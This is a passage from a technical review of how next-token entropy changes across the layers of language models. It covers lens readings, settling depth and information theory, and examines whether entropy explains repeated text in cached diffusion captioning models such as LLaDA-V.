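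In the two Llama models, removing the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma 2 models, removing the layers with large rises did more damage than removing those with large falls, but the reverse was true in the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter version. Ali and colleagues conclude that expansion is usually the more important of the two.

A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that removing an early layer may ruin a model regardless of how entropy changes there. Entropy in these models starts low and then climbs, so the layer with the largest rise is probably one of the first few. *Surfing the Activation Wave* cites earlier work in which many middle layers were partly interchangeable, while early and late layers had more distinct functions. LLaMA2-7B, for instance, needs the large activations that appear in its layer 2.

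Random removal doesn't control for depth. In a 28-layer model, a randomly chosen layer is one of the first three only about 11 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison would remove a layer that is at nearly the same depth but hardly changes entropy. Until someone runs that comparison, the result could mean that Llama models depend on the rise in entropy or just that they depend on their first layers.

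### What an ideal lens would show

There is a good theoretical reason to expect entropy to fall on average. Let p be the model's final distribution for a text, and let Sₗ be everything that can be read at layer l. Both vary from text to text. Some texts look the same at layer l even though the model will end with different predictions for them. The best reading for such a group is the average of their final distributions:

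qₗ = E[p | Sₗ]

This choice minimises the average KL divergence from p, which a tuned lens is also trained to do. A tuned lens only approximates this choice, because a single linear correction can't use all the information in the vector.

Now suppose that Sₗ₊₁ contains everything in Sₗ and possibly more. Texts that looked the same at layer l then divide into smaller groups at the next layer, and the old reading is the average of the new ones:

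qₗ = E[qₗ₊₁ | Sₗ]

Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as its parts have on average. So

H(qₗ) ≥ E[H(qₗ₊₁) | Sₗ]

and averaging both sides over all texts gives

E[H(qₗ)] ≥ E[H(qₗ₊₁)]

In an example with two equally common texts, the model's final probabilities are 0.9 for "France" and 0.1 for "Texas" on one text, and the reverse on the other. At a layer where nothing distinguishes the texts, the ideal reading is 0.5 for each word, with an entropy of 1 bit. At a layer where the vector shows which text it is, the ideal reading is the final distribution, with an entropy of 0.47 bits for either text.

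The inequality applies only to the average, so entropy can rise on a single prompt even with a perfect lens. Suppose the model's final prediction is (0.99, 0.01) on nine texts out of ten and (0.5, 0.5) on the tenth. At a layer that does not yet distinguish the texts, the ideal reading is (0.941, 0.059) for all of them, with an entropy of 0.32 bits. By the final layer, mean entropy has fallen to 0.17 bits, but entropy on the tenth text has risen to 1 bit. A rise on one prompt may therefore just show that the model has distinguished a hard case from easier ones.

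A falling average shows only that the readings are getting closer to the model's own output, which may itself be wrong.

The average rise in entropy in Llama models can't happen under these assumptions, so at least one of them is false. The most likely to be false is the assumption that the logit lens decodes each layer ideally. After one layer, the vector at "of" probably contains little information from the rest of the text, and almost any noun could follow "of", so an ideal decoding would spread probability over many words. The low entropy at this depth seems to come from the lens assigning too much probability to a few tokens.

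The assumption that Sₗ only grows finer can also fail. A layer can overwrite part of a vector or turn it into a form the lens can't decode, which can make previously distinguishable texts look alike again. The average must also cover the same mix of texts that defined the ideal reading. If a researcher fits a lens on ordinary text but tests it only on ambiguous questions, mean entropy can rise with depth.

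### Where should entropy end?

Under an ideal lens, mean entropy falls to the mean entropy of the model's final distributions, which isn't necessarily low. A good model should have high entropy at the last layer on open-ended text. For example, "Paris is the capital of" has one good continuation, but "The best thing about Paris is" has hundreds, and a model that assigned a probability of 0.97 to one of them would be badly calibrated.

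Even fairly constrained answers contain uncertain positions. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded the output entropy of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters as they answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Mean entropy ranged from 0.12 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 0.68 in Gemma-3-1B. In every model, at least a tenth of the tokens had an entropy of practically zero. The highest value, in Gemma, was 5.66, equivalent to an even choice among at least 50 tokens.

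It is thus reasonable to expect a "low, stable value" in the deep layers for a question with a short factual answer, but not for a story. It makes more sense to ask at which layer the reading gets close to the model's final distribution, whatever that distribution's entropy. Hu measured this with the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the last layer's, which decreased gradually with depth in gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B.

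### Early guesses

Predictions read from the first layer usually differ from the final ones. Gupta and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the tuned lens's top token at each layer. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of these tokens were among the 10 most common in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80 per cent of those common first-layer predictions had changed by the last layer, as had almost all first-layer predictions outside the 100 most common tokens.

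Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context available, so the best guess is a frequent word, which later layers replace with one that suits the text. Researchers disagree about whether the early readings reflect the vector or only the lens's constant term, but the readings are provisional in either case.

It is less clear whether these guesses are confident, because a token can rank first with a low probability. If the lens returns the average of the model's outputs, for example, "the" might rank first with a probability of only a few per cent, and the entropy would be high. The confident early readings come from the logit lens in Llama models, where entropy starts low. Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that most first-layer guesses in Llama3-8B also changed later. Together, the studies suggest that an early reading can be both confident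 and wrong, though the confidence may come from the logit lens rather than the model.

Their patching test between tasks supports the idea that early layers don't commit the model to a set of answers. When an early vector from a sentiment question was patched into a multiple-choice question, the model still answered with a letter, so later layers could still gather the right set of options.

Entropy can be low before the model distinguishes the right answer from the other candidates, because only a few tokens are still in contention. On sentiment questions, both labels were near the top of Pythia-6.9B's readings by about the middle layers. "Positive" then stayed ahead of "negative" on average until the last layer, which looks more like a default than a prediction based on each text. On multiple-choice questions, the leading letter kept changing, with some bias towards A.

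### When does the prediction settle?

A token's settling depth is the layer at which the prediction read from the model's intermediate state matches the final prediction. Researchers define it in different ways, which can give different depths for the same token.

Hu measures when a prediction settles by finding the earliest layer from which the top token stays the same until the end. By this measure, predictions settle late in most models, with more than half settling in the last quarter of the layers in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The share was 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B. In gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, entropy fell before the top token settled, which means the distribution first concentrates on a few candidates and the final top token emerges later.

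The low figure for Llama-3.1-8B may be due to repetitive output rather than its architecture. It was the only model in the group without further training after pretraining, and in one run of 2,048 tokens it fell into a short loop and used only 45 different tokens. A token that the model has just written many times is easy to predict, so the prediction may settle at an earlier layer than it would in ordinary text.

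Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole distributions instead of top tokens. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

A token counts as settled from the first layer where the divergence between the reading and the final distribution is 0.5 or less. This threshold is loose, since the maximum divergence is 1 with base-2 logarithms. For example, if the model ends up almost certain of "France", the token settles once a layer gives "France" a probability of about 0.3. The token still counts as settled even if later readings move away from the final distribution.

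When GPT-OSS-120B answered a science question, its predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers. Its predictions of the answer, "13", and of tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled in much deeper layers. When "13" came up again, the prediction settled in a shallower layer than it had the first time.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar order with the tuned lens. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so around layer 20. For factual answers of three tokens, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27 of Pythia's 32, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This makes sense, since "City" is easy to predict after "New York".

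The result for function words is weaker than it looks. If the lens gives "the" by default in the early layers, the prediction will seem to settle early whenever the model ends up predicting "the", even though the model hasn't yet processed the text. The results for facts are harder to explain this way because names of places and people aren't default guesses.

For multiple-choice questions, settling can be abrupt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at each layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. These are their results for 100 questions that require common sense:

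| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy just before | Accuracy at that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The size of the largest improvement in rank is more informative than the existence of a layer where it occurs, since every model must have one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from chance to its final level in about one layer, while the other two models still had 16 or 17 points to gain after their largest improvement. The layer with the largest improvement was the same for Qwen on all four sets of questions, but in Llama it moved from layer 18 to 23 on the hardest set. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised accuracy without shifting this layer.

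Accuracy near 25 per cent before the jump shows that the logit lens can't find the answer in those earlier layers. The model may already have worked out which option is right but not yet connected it to its label. The change was sharper with letters and ordinary numerals as labels than with roman numerals.

A word's probability in the lens readings can rise in late layers and then fall again. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions such as what the capital of France is, while forbidding the obvious answer. The forbidden word had almost no probability in the readings before layer 22 of 28. In the prompts that most strongly favored the word, its probability then rose steeply. It kept rising to an average of 0.86 when the model went on to output the word, but peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22 when the model avoided it.

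Rana confirmed by patching that these late layers matter. In cases where the model had obeyed the prohibition, copying vectors from a run without it into a run with it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38. This worked in layers 20 to 27, but copying in early layers had no effect. Someone who stopped reading the model's predictions at layer 25 would have seen growing support for a word that the model then rejected.

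### What "information accumulates" can mean

Papers often explain falling entropy by saying that information accumulates with depth. Whether this is true depends on which information we mean and how we decode it.

For the model as a whole, it is false in the standard sense. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let X be the text and Hₗ the vectors at all positions after layer l. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's vectors and fixed weights, without looking at the text again. The data-processing inequality states that such a computation can't add information about its original source:

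I(X; H₁) ≥ I(X; H₂) ≥ I(X; H₃) ≥ …

The same holds for information about the next word. Together, the vectors in the first layer hold at least as much information about both as the vectors in any later layer.

A single position can gain information, however, as "of" does when a head copies something from "Paris". This doesn't violate the inequality, because the information was already present at another position. An anchor token could gather information in this way.

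Cho and colleagues used their binary autoencoder to estimate this growth in Llama 3.2-1B. The autoencoder turns each vector into a string of zeros and ones, and the entropy of the strings measures how much the vectors vary between texts. Across 262,144 texts, the estimated entropy at a fixed position was higher in deeper layers. It also rose with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which happened later in deep layers than in shallow ones. Since a vector at a given layer depends only on the text up to that point, greater variation means it carries more information about that text. The added information may not help predict the next word, because it could concern details that don't affect that word.

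Information can also become easier to use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define usable information relative to a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The usable information in a vector is the lowest average loss the family can achieve without the vector minus the lowest it can achieve with it. Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation.

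Suppose a vector holds two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the answer is "France" if they differ and "Texas" if they match. The vector determines the answer, but the best linear reader can only give each word a probability of 0.5, an entropy of 1 bit. If a feed-forward layer then adds a third number that is 1 when the first two differ and 0 when they match, a linear reader can get every answer right. The entropy of its prediction drops from 1 bit to nearly zero, although the vector contains no new information about the text.

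Usable information is probably the best description of what a lens measures, since a lens can extract only some of the information in a vector. The concept also explains how the feed-forward layers studied by Geva and colleagues can add "Marvel" to the vector at "Iron Man". The layers use the model's weights to put a related fact in a form that a simple method like a lens can extract, without adding any information about the prompt.

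### Does predictive information peak before the end?

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) report results in *The Generalization Ridge* that seem to contradict the idea that predictions keep improving with depth. They estimated the mutual information between the vector at the last position and the true next token, and report that it rises through the early and middle layers, peaks before the last few and then declines. They tested GPT-2 Small and Medium, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on the task being tested.

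Their clearest example is an artificial task for GPT-2 Small. The model sees a sequence of numbers that goes up by a fixed step and wraps around at 13, mixed with random numbers that it should ignore, and must give the next number in the sequence. The researchers also tested sequences that wrap around at other values. Accuracy here is the accuracy of answers read out directly after each layer:

| Layer | Estimated information | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, wrapping elsewhere |
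|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.019 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53% | 57% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79% | 53% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93% | 50% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers hold knowledge that generalises, while the last layers memorise patterns from training. Accuracy on the unfamiliar sequences fell from 57 to 50 per cent. They also gave each layer an adjustable weight, left everything else fixed, and found that models relied less on the final layer when the test data differed from the training data. These results are some evidence that the last layers specialise.

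The estimate of information can't be right, because it is the same at layer 12 as at layer 6, although answers read from layer 12 are 93 per cent correct on familiar sequences and answers read from layer 6 are never correct. By Fano's inequality, 93 per cent accuracy requires at least about 3.1 bits of information if the 13 possible answers are equally common.

The likely cause is the estimator, which works from distances between vectors. It scales every vector to length 1 and treats two vectors as similar if they are close together. If all the vectors in the last layer point in nearly the same direction, it treats them as almost identical and returns an estimate near zero, even if the small differences between them determine the answer. Other ways of measuring similarity gave the same trend, but they may share the problem.

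### Matrix entropy follows another curve

Matrix entropy, which measures how evenly a layer's vectors spread over different directions, doesn't rise and fall with prediction entropy. If a model gives nearly all the probability to a different next word at each of 100 positions, prediction entropy is near zero, but matrix entropy may be high because the vectors must differ to produce different words. If the vectors are nearly identical and each gives a flat distribution, prediction entropy is high and matrix entropy is low.

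*Surfing the Activation Wave* measured matrix entropy in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen, entropy was high in the early layers, low in the middle and highest at layer 28 of 36. It then dropped from 0.47 to 0.04 at the last layer. In Llama, entropy fell from 0.72 at its late peak to 0.53 at the end. The values varied most between prompts in the first and last layers, so an average curve is least reliable there.

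The low values in the middle layers partly reflect the very long vectors of attention sinks. The late peak seems to be useful in practice, at least in Qwen3-4B. *Surfing the Activation Wave* applies it to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The small model uses the large one's hidden vectors, so the choice of layer affects how many of its drafts the large model accepts. Vectors from layer 28 alone did at least as well as the usual combination of three layers, and better than those from the last layer alone. The three layers with the lowest combined matrix entropy gave the worst results.

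The last layer's vector only has to predict the next token, whereas a drafting model also has to predict the tokens after that. The final layers could plausibly discard some information that isn't needed for the next token, even as the prediction becomes more certain.

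## Does repeated text arise when entropy fails to converge?

If prediction entropy normally falls in a model's deep layers, something might have gone wrong at a position where it stays high. Zhao and colleagues use this idea to explain repeated text. Diffusion models that describe images are slow, so programs often speed them up with a cache, which reuses old calculations. With a cache, LLaDA-V's description of a barn included "The the sky is is a soft blue,". The researchers call this repetition the "Repeat Curse". In their account, text repeats when caching scatters the attention that positions normally give to their neighbour window and keeps the window's entropy high in the deep layers.

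There is very good evidence that caching causes the repetition, but much weaker evidence that high entropy does. In *CoTA++*, a follow-up to the original paper, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that refreshing a few old states at the right moment removed most of the repetition, while penalising high entropy alone left repetition in 94 per cent of long captions.

### What the cache reuses

A masked diffusion model normally recalculates every position at each denoising step. dLLM-Cache, the method in the main experiments, stores the results and recalculates only some of them:

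- every 25 steps, the prompt, including the image
- every seven steps, the whole output
- at the steps in between, the quarter of output positions whose vectors have changed most

In a 128-token caption, a quarter of the positions is 32. The other 96 keep states from an earlier step, when more of the text was blank.

Zhao and colleagues had LLaDA-V describe 500 photographs and counted a caption as repetitive if any two neighbouring tokens were identical. The cache raised the share of repetitive captions from 6.9 to 82.3 per cent with a limit of 512 tokens, and from 3.3 to 65.6 per cent with a limit of 64. A single doubled comma was enough for a caption to count, but the damage was often severe. At the 512-token limit, an average of 14.3 per cent of neighbouring pairs were identical with the cache, compared with 0.2 per cent without it.

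### The three findings

The paper explains this with three findings:

1. The tokens in the neighbour window act as anchors, which gather information across layers and guide the final prediction.
2. In normal decoding, the entropy of these tokens converges in the deeper layers.
3. Repetition tends to occur when caching disrupts the information flow from these tokens and their entropy fails to converge.

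In the third finding, Zhao and colleagues attribute repetition to the loss of anchors. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) reverses this, citing their work for the idea that anchors lead to repetition.

The evidence for anchors comes from attention maps of LLaDA-V and MMaDA, another diffusion model that takes images. The maps have a bright diagonal from the first denoising step to the last, meaning that positions give much of their attention to the tokens beside them. With the cache, the diagonal fades and the attention looks scattered.

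These anchors are very different from label words because the neighbour window depends only on distance, so every token is an anchor for the tokens next to it. The maps show that attention is mostly local, which is unsurprising in a language model. They don't show that the neighbours gather information from elsewhere or that the prediction depends on that information. The paper has no equivalent of the tests that supported label words as anchors, such as replacing a neighbour's keys or values with those from another text.

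In the follow-up, Zhao and colleagues measured the scattering in 94 captions that repeat under the cache. They calculated the share of a position's attention to the output that falls within five positions on either side. The cache reduced this share 2.8 to 7.6 times as much near repeated tokens as elsewhere, depending on the layers. The loss near repeated tokens still averaged only about a tenth of the original local attention, so the first paper's phrase "random attention allocation" is too strong.

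Diffusion language models also have attention sinks, and one appears in MMaDA's attention maps as a vertical band in layer 22. According to *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), these sinks tend to fall on tokens with a semantic or structural role. The sinks move, and masking them does little harm, so the models don't seem to depend on any single anchor. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the moving sink consistently has the smallest norm (vector length) of any token, as sinks do in autoregressive models. It also suggests that the movement makes generation less stable, though this is only a hypothesis.

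### How different are the entropy curves?

The evidence on entropy comes from logit-lens readings of LLaDA-V, which has 32 layers. In normal captions, the entropy of the neighbour window drops sharply around layers 26 to 30, but around repeated tokens it stays high in those layers. Zhao and colleagues also averaged the curves over 100 samples, and the averages with and without caching separated in the same layers.

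In the follow-up, the mean entropy over layers 26 to 30 was 13.7 bits at repeated tokens and 10.1 bits at other tokens. An entropy of 10.1 bits equals an even choice among about 1,100 tokens, so predictions at the other tokens are also uncertain in these layers. Entropy at the repeated tokens does converge, but only in the last two layers, and the program can measure high confidence at the output.

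Late convergence is also common at tokens that are not repeats. Entropy had not halved before layer 31 at 79 per cent of repeated tokens and 36 per cent of other tokens. Because the other tokens were nearly 12 times as numerous, only about one in six late-converging positions held a repeat.

These readings come from the end of generation, when "the the" is already in the text. The model was trained on ordinary writing, which rarely contains a second "the", so the repetition may have raised the entropy. Zhao and colleagues also took readings just before the program filled each position, using only the neighbours it had already filled. Where the neighbours' entropy was in the highest fifth, 21.2 per cent of the new tokens were repeats, compared with 4.6 per cent elsewhere. High entropy can thus come before a repeat and help to predict it, but old states in the cache could be causing both.

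### The two parts of CoTA

CoTA, the remedy in the first paper, needs no retraining. One part multiplies the attention weight from position i to position j by a factor that shrinks with distance:

Gᵢⱼ = γ + (1 − γ) · exp(−(|i − j| / τ)²)

With the paper's settings, τ = 5 and γ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.93 at a distance of two positions, 0.68 at five and 0.51 at ten. Beyond that it stays close to 0.5.

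The factor is never above 1, so it can strengthen nearby attention only in relation to distant attention. Whether it does more depends on whether the program then rescales the weights to sum to one, and the printed algorithm has no such step. Suppose a position gives 0.3 of its attention to tokens two positions away and 0.7 to distant ones:

| | Nearby | Distant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
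| After the decay | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| After the decay and rescaling | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |

Without rescaling, the "enhanced" nearby attention falls slightly, and the head has less influence on the residual stream. If the rule covers the whole sequence, as the algorithm seems to imply, it also roughly halves the caption's attention to most of the image, which is a strange change to make when the model's task is to describe that image.

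The other part of CoTA changes the order in which the program fills the blanks. Normally it fills the positions with the highest confidence c(i), the probability of the most likely token. CoTA first adds up the normalised entropy of each token over the deep layers:

E(j) = Σ H(pⱼₗ) / log V, summed over layers l = 26 to 30

Here pⱼₗ is the logit-lens distribution for position j at layer l, and V is the vocabulary size. It then adds the values for the neighbour window C(i) to the confidence, with α = 0.75:

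score(i) = c(i) + α · Σ E(j), summed over the positions j in C(i)

The paper calls the entropy term a penalty, but the formula has a plus sign. As printed, it would strongly favour blanks in the most uncertain surroundings. Over three positions and five layers, the entropy term has a maximum of 15, or 11.25 after multiplying by α, while the confidence can't exceed 1. The conference version has the same plus sign.

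The follow-up subtracts the entropy instead. It also averages over layers and neighbours, leaves out the candidate position itself, and uses a coefficient of 0.25. The penalty is then at most 0.25, so it matters mainly when two candidates have similar confidence. The original experiments presumably used subtraction too, since adding the term should have worsened the results, but confirming this would require checking the released code.

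### How well CoTA worked

With both parts of CoTA, the share of repetitive captions returned to about its uncached level:

| LLaDA-V | 512 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Cache | 82.3% | 65.6% |
| Cache and the weaker part of CoTA | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Cache and the stronger part of CoTA | 8.0% | 4.6% |
| Cache and both parts | 6.3% | 3.0% |

It isn't clear which part is stronger. The preprint attributes the better results to the attention part, while Zhao and colleagues attribute the same numbers to the entropy part in the conference version.

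The long captions that still repeated with CoTA seem to have been as repetitive as those that repeated with the cache alone. With CoTA, 1.2 per cent of neighbouring pairs were identical on average. If all of these pairs were in the 6.3 per cent of captions that repeated, about 19 per cent of the pairs in those captions were identical. The same calculation for the cache alone gives 17 per cent.

On MMaDA the method was much less successful. The cache raised the share of repetitive outputs from 6 to 55 per cent, and CoTA lowered it only to 30 per cent. The attention part alone lowered it to 29 per cent, and the entropy part alone to 35. But the share of identical pairs returned to normal, falling from 4.4 to 0.6 per cent, so most of the remaining repeats must have been short. With SlowFast, another caching method, CoTA reduced repetition in LLaDA-V from 69.2 to 5.6 per cent.

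CoTA also fully restored LLaDA-V's score on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images, after the cache had lowered it from 59.7 to 54.9. Forbidding repeated word pairs reduced the repetition, but the score was still only 54.0, so the cache must do some harm besides causing visible repeats. In the follow-up's version of this test, CoTA raised the score only from 55.9 to 57.0, compared with 60.4 without the cache.

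Some settings matter more than the theory suggests. On MathVerse, another mathematics test, widening the neighbour window from three tokens to five raised the share of identical pairs from 1.2 to 3.3 per cent. Turning off the attention part, by setting γ to 1 so that every factor is 1, raised the share only to 1.7 per cent. If neighbours are anchors, it is odd that adding two more does more harm than removing the attention part.

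The choice of layers is a bigger problem. These are the shares of repetitive captions at 512 tokens when the entropy term used different layers:

| Layers in the entropy term | Repetitive captions |
|---|---|
| None (cache only) | 85% |
| 1–10 | 81% |
| 21–25 | 73% |
| 25–30 | 23% |
| 26–30 | 10% |
| 26–32 | 12% |

Zhao and colleagues chose layers 26 to 30 because the cached and uncached entropy curves differed most there, so the size of the gap is not independent evidence that those layers matter. Starting at layer 25 instead of 26 raises repetition from 10 to 23 per cent, even though five of the six layers are the same. If entropy at layer 25 is still high almost everywhere, including it should add about the same amount to every score and hardly change their order. Such a large increase suggests that the method is fragile or the measurements are noisy.

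### Old output states are the cause

The paper's most convincing experiments change the cache itself. When the program cached only the prompt, no captions repeated, even if it recalculated the prompt only every 25 steps. When it cached the output as well and relied on fixed refreshes, repetition increased with the interval between them:

| Refresh of the whole output | Repetitive captions |
|---|---|
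| Every step | 0% |
| Every 3 steps | 79.9% |
| Every 5 steps | 87.4% |
| Every 7 steps | 89.7% |

With a seven-step interval, refreshing a larger share of positions at the steps in between also reduced repetition, from 89.7 per cent with no such refreshes to 29.7 per cent when they covered three-quarters of the output and zero when they covered all of it. The follow-up found much the same on 500 captions. Caching methods that reuse few or no output states caused little or no extra repetition. These experiments varied reuse directly and repetition rose with it, so they establish that reusing old output states causes the repetition.

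A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the model has to fill two blanks in "Paris is ___ ___ capital" and assigns equal probability to "the fashion capital" and "now the capital". The word "the" then has a probability of 0.5 in each blank, though it should never fill both. If the program puts "the" in the first blank and recalculates the second position, the model will choose "fashion". If the program reuses the old state of the second position, "the" still has a probability of 0.5 there, and the result may be "Paris is the the capital".

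This explanation doesn't involve deep-layer entropy. It also predicts that most repeated tokens will be common words that could fit in several places. In 200 repetitive samples, 98 per cent contained a repeated "the" and 76 per cent a repeated "of". The explanation fits the longest repeats less well, such as a run of 455 identical tokens in the follow-up.

Zhao and colleagues also show why dLLM-Cache leaves the wrong states out of date. When the program fills a blank with a word, the vector at that position changes a lot, so the cache refreshes it. While a position is still blank, its input doesn't change, so its vector looks stable and the cache skips it. In the second half of generation, between full refreshes, the cache refreshed blank positions less than 0.1 per cent of the time. As a result, the states of the blanks that the program was about to fill were among the most out of date.

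A position's state was typically four steps old when the program filled it with a repeated token, and one step old otherwise. The rate of repetition also followed the refresh cycle, rising from 4.9 per cent at a full refresh to 9.7 per cent four steps later. This pattern is good evidence that old states contribute to repetition, because the caption's content has no obvious connection with the timing of the refreshes.

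### Does high entropy add anything?

In the follow-up, the researchers reserved four refreshes per step for the blanks with the highest confidence, which are the ones the program is most likely to fill next. The total number of refreshes stayed the same. They compared this with an entropy penalty and with recalculating the attention of some blanks in layers 25 to 32:

| Change to the cached model | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
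|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Entropy penalty | 59.6% | 94.0% |
| Recalculated attention | 20.6% | 62.0% |
| Recalculated attention and entropy penalty | 11.4% | 47.4% |
| Reserved refreshes | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Reserved refreshes and entropy penalty | 6.6% | 12.2% |
| All three | 2.4% | 8.2% |
| *No cache* | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Used alone, the entropy penalty makes captions less repetitive. At 512 tokens, it reduced the share of identical pairs from 14.7 to 1.7 per cent, although nearly every caption still contained at least one. But once the program refreshes the right blanks, adding the penalty slightly raises the share of repetitive captions. If the program also recalculates attention, the penalty helps a little. One would expect a bigger benefit if high entropy were the main cause of repetition.

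The amount of repetition also depends on which blanks get the refreshes. In a test on 100 captions with six reserved refreshes, 3 per cent of the captions were repetitive when the refreshes went to the blanks with the highest confidence, 57 per cent when they went to those with the highest entropy, and 98 per cent when they went to those with the most scattered attention, which was no better than the plain cache. So neither entropy nor scattered attention is a good guide to where the old states cause repetition.

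The follow-up also casts doubt on the original attention result. It uses the label "CoTA" for recalculated attention combined with an entropy penalty, but recalculating attention isn't the same as multiplying it by a distance factor. With a distance bias added to the stored attention, 98 per cent of captions were repetitive, compared with 96 per cent under the plain cache. This bias may not be exactly the rule in the first paper, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a rule reduced repetition from 82.3 to about 10 per cent. The original program may have had to recalculate the attention weights before multiplying them, in which case the recalculation may have caused most of the reduction.

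### Separating cause from symptom

An entropy penalty could reduce repetition even if high entropy is a symptom rather than a cause. The penalty makes the program wait before filling blanks near uncertain tokens, and meanwhile the cache may refresh those tokens' states. A useful control would delay the same number of blanks at random and record how old the cached states were when the program filled each blank.

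Cheong, Son and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyCache*, treat high entropy as a symptom of outdated cached states. They found that the entropy of newly filled tokens correlates with how far the cached states have drifted from their correct values, so their program recalculates when entropy is high. They measure the entropy of the final prediction rather than of layers 26 to 30, but the logic is similar. In the preprint, Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that outdated states contribute to entropy failing to converge, which would put the outdated states first in the causal chain.

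Some evidence suggests that the age of a state is only part of the explanation. Zhao and colleagues report that repeated tokens still have higher entropy than other tokens whose states are equally old. Age also accounts for 81 per cent of the extra loss of local attention near repeats in the shallow layers, but only 5 per cent in the deep layers. However, this measure covers only the age of a position's own state, and its neighbours' states may also be out of date.

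A patching experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher would run LLaDA-V without a cache, so that every state is current, and pause just before it fills a blank. They would then replace the neighbouring tokens' vectors in layers 26 to 30 with high-entropy vectors from another caption. As a control, they would repeat this with low-entropy vectors from the same caption. If high entropy causes repetition, only the high-entropy vectors should produce repeats. If neither set produces repeats, or both do equally, the entropy is probably a symptom.

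The reverse test is harder to interpret. One could keep the cache and replace the neighbours' vectors with low-entropy ones from an uncached run, but those vectors would also be up to date. If the repetition stopped, either the lower entropy or the updated vectors could be the cause. A control would need up-to-date vectors with the same high entropy as the vectors they replace.

### Repetition without an old cache

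Diffusion models can also repeat themselves without a cache. In *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026), LLaDA-V generated 64 tokens in 16 steps, or four per step, and wrote phrases such as "clock clock tower". The paper attributes this repetition to a drift in what it calls the mask prior.

*Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. A program that fills several blanks at once often chooses each token from that position's own distribution, so tokens that are plausible individually can be inconsistent together. In the "Paris" example, drawing a word for each blank independently gives "the the" a probability of 0.25. As with an old cache, the program chooses a token without taking account of the one next to it. But this explanation can't account for the repetition in the follow-up, where the program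 normally filled only one blank per step.

Outdated cached states can't explain repetition in ordinary autoregressive models either, because the causal mask keeps their stored keys and values exact. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao et al., 2025) found features that become highly active when a model repeats itself, and found that suppressing them reduced the repetition. This is more direct evidence than a correlation with entropy, because the experiment changes the proposed cause. The finding needn't conflict with the cache explanation, since similar features might help produce the second "the" in a diffusion model once an outdated state has made it likely.

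Yona and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, study nearly the opposite failure, in which language models asked to repeat one word many times often drift into unrelated text. The researchers trace this drift to long runs of the same token, which disrupt the mechanism behind attention sinks. Their work does not explain why a model starts to repeat itself.

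In Hu's experiment, the model that fell into a loop was also the one whose predictions settled earliest, so repetition in autoregressive models may not coincide with high entropy in the deep layers. If so, late convergence is not a general sign of repetition, and the pattern in LLaDA-V may be specific to text that a diffusion model generates from outdated states.

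## Can entropy across layers predict errors or attacks?

In LLaDA-V, high entropy helped to predict repeated words, although outdated cached states were the more likely cause. Entropy can therefore help predict an error even when it does not explain it. Several studies use entropy across layers as a predictor to flag false answers, detect attacks or choose among candidate answers.

Such a study might show that entropy correlates with errors in one collection of examples, that the correlation holds for new datasets or models, or that entropy explains why the errors happen. A high score on held-out examples from the same collection is evidence only of a correlation within that collection. The entropy of the final output and the length and topic of the text take little compute to measure, so reading every layer is worthwhile only if it predicts better than they do.

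### Flagging false answers

*TriLens* describes a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. As the model processes a question and an answer, the detector computes logit-lens entropy at three places in each layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. This gives 96 numbers for the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, and a small neural network learns to classify the answer from them.

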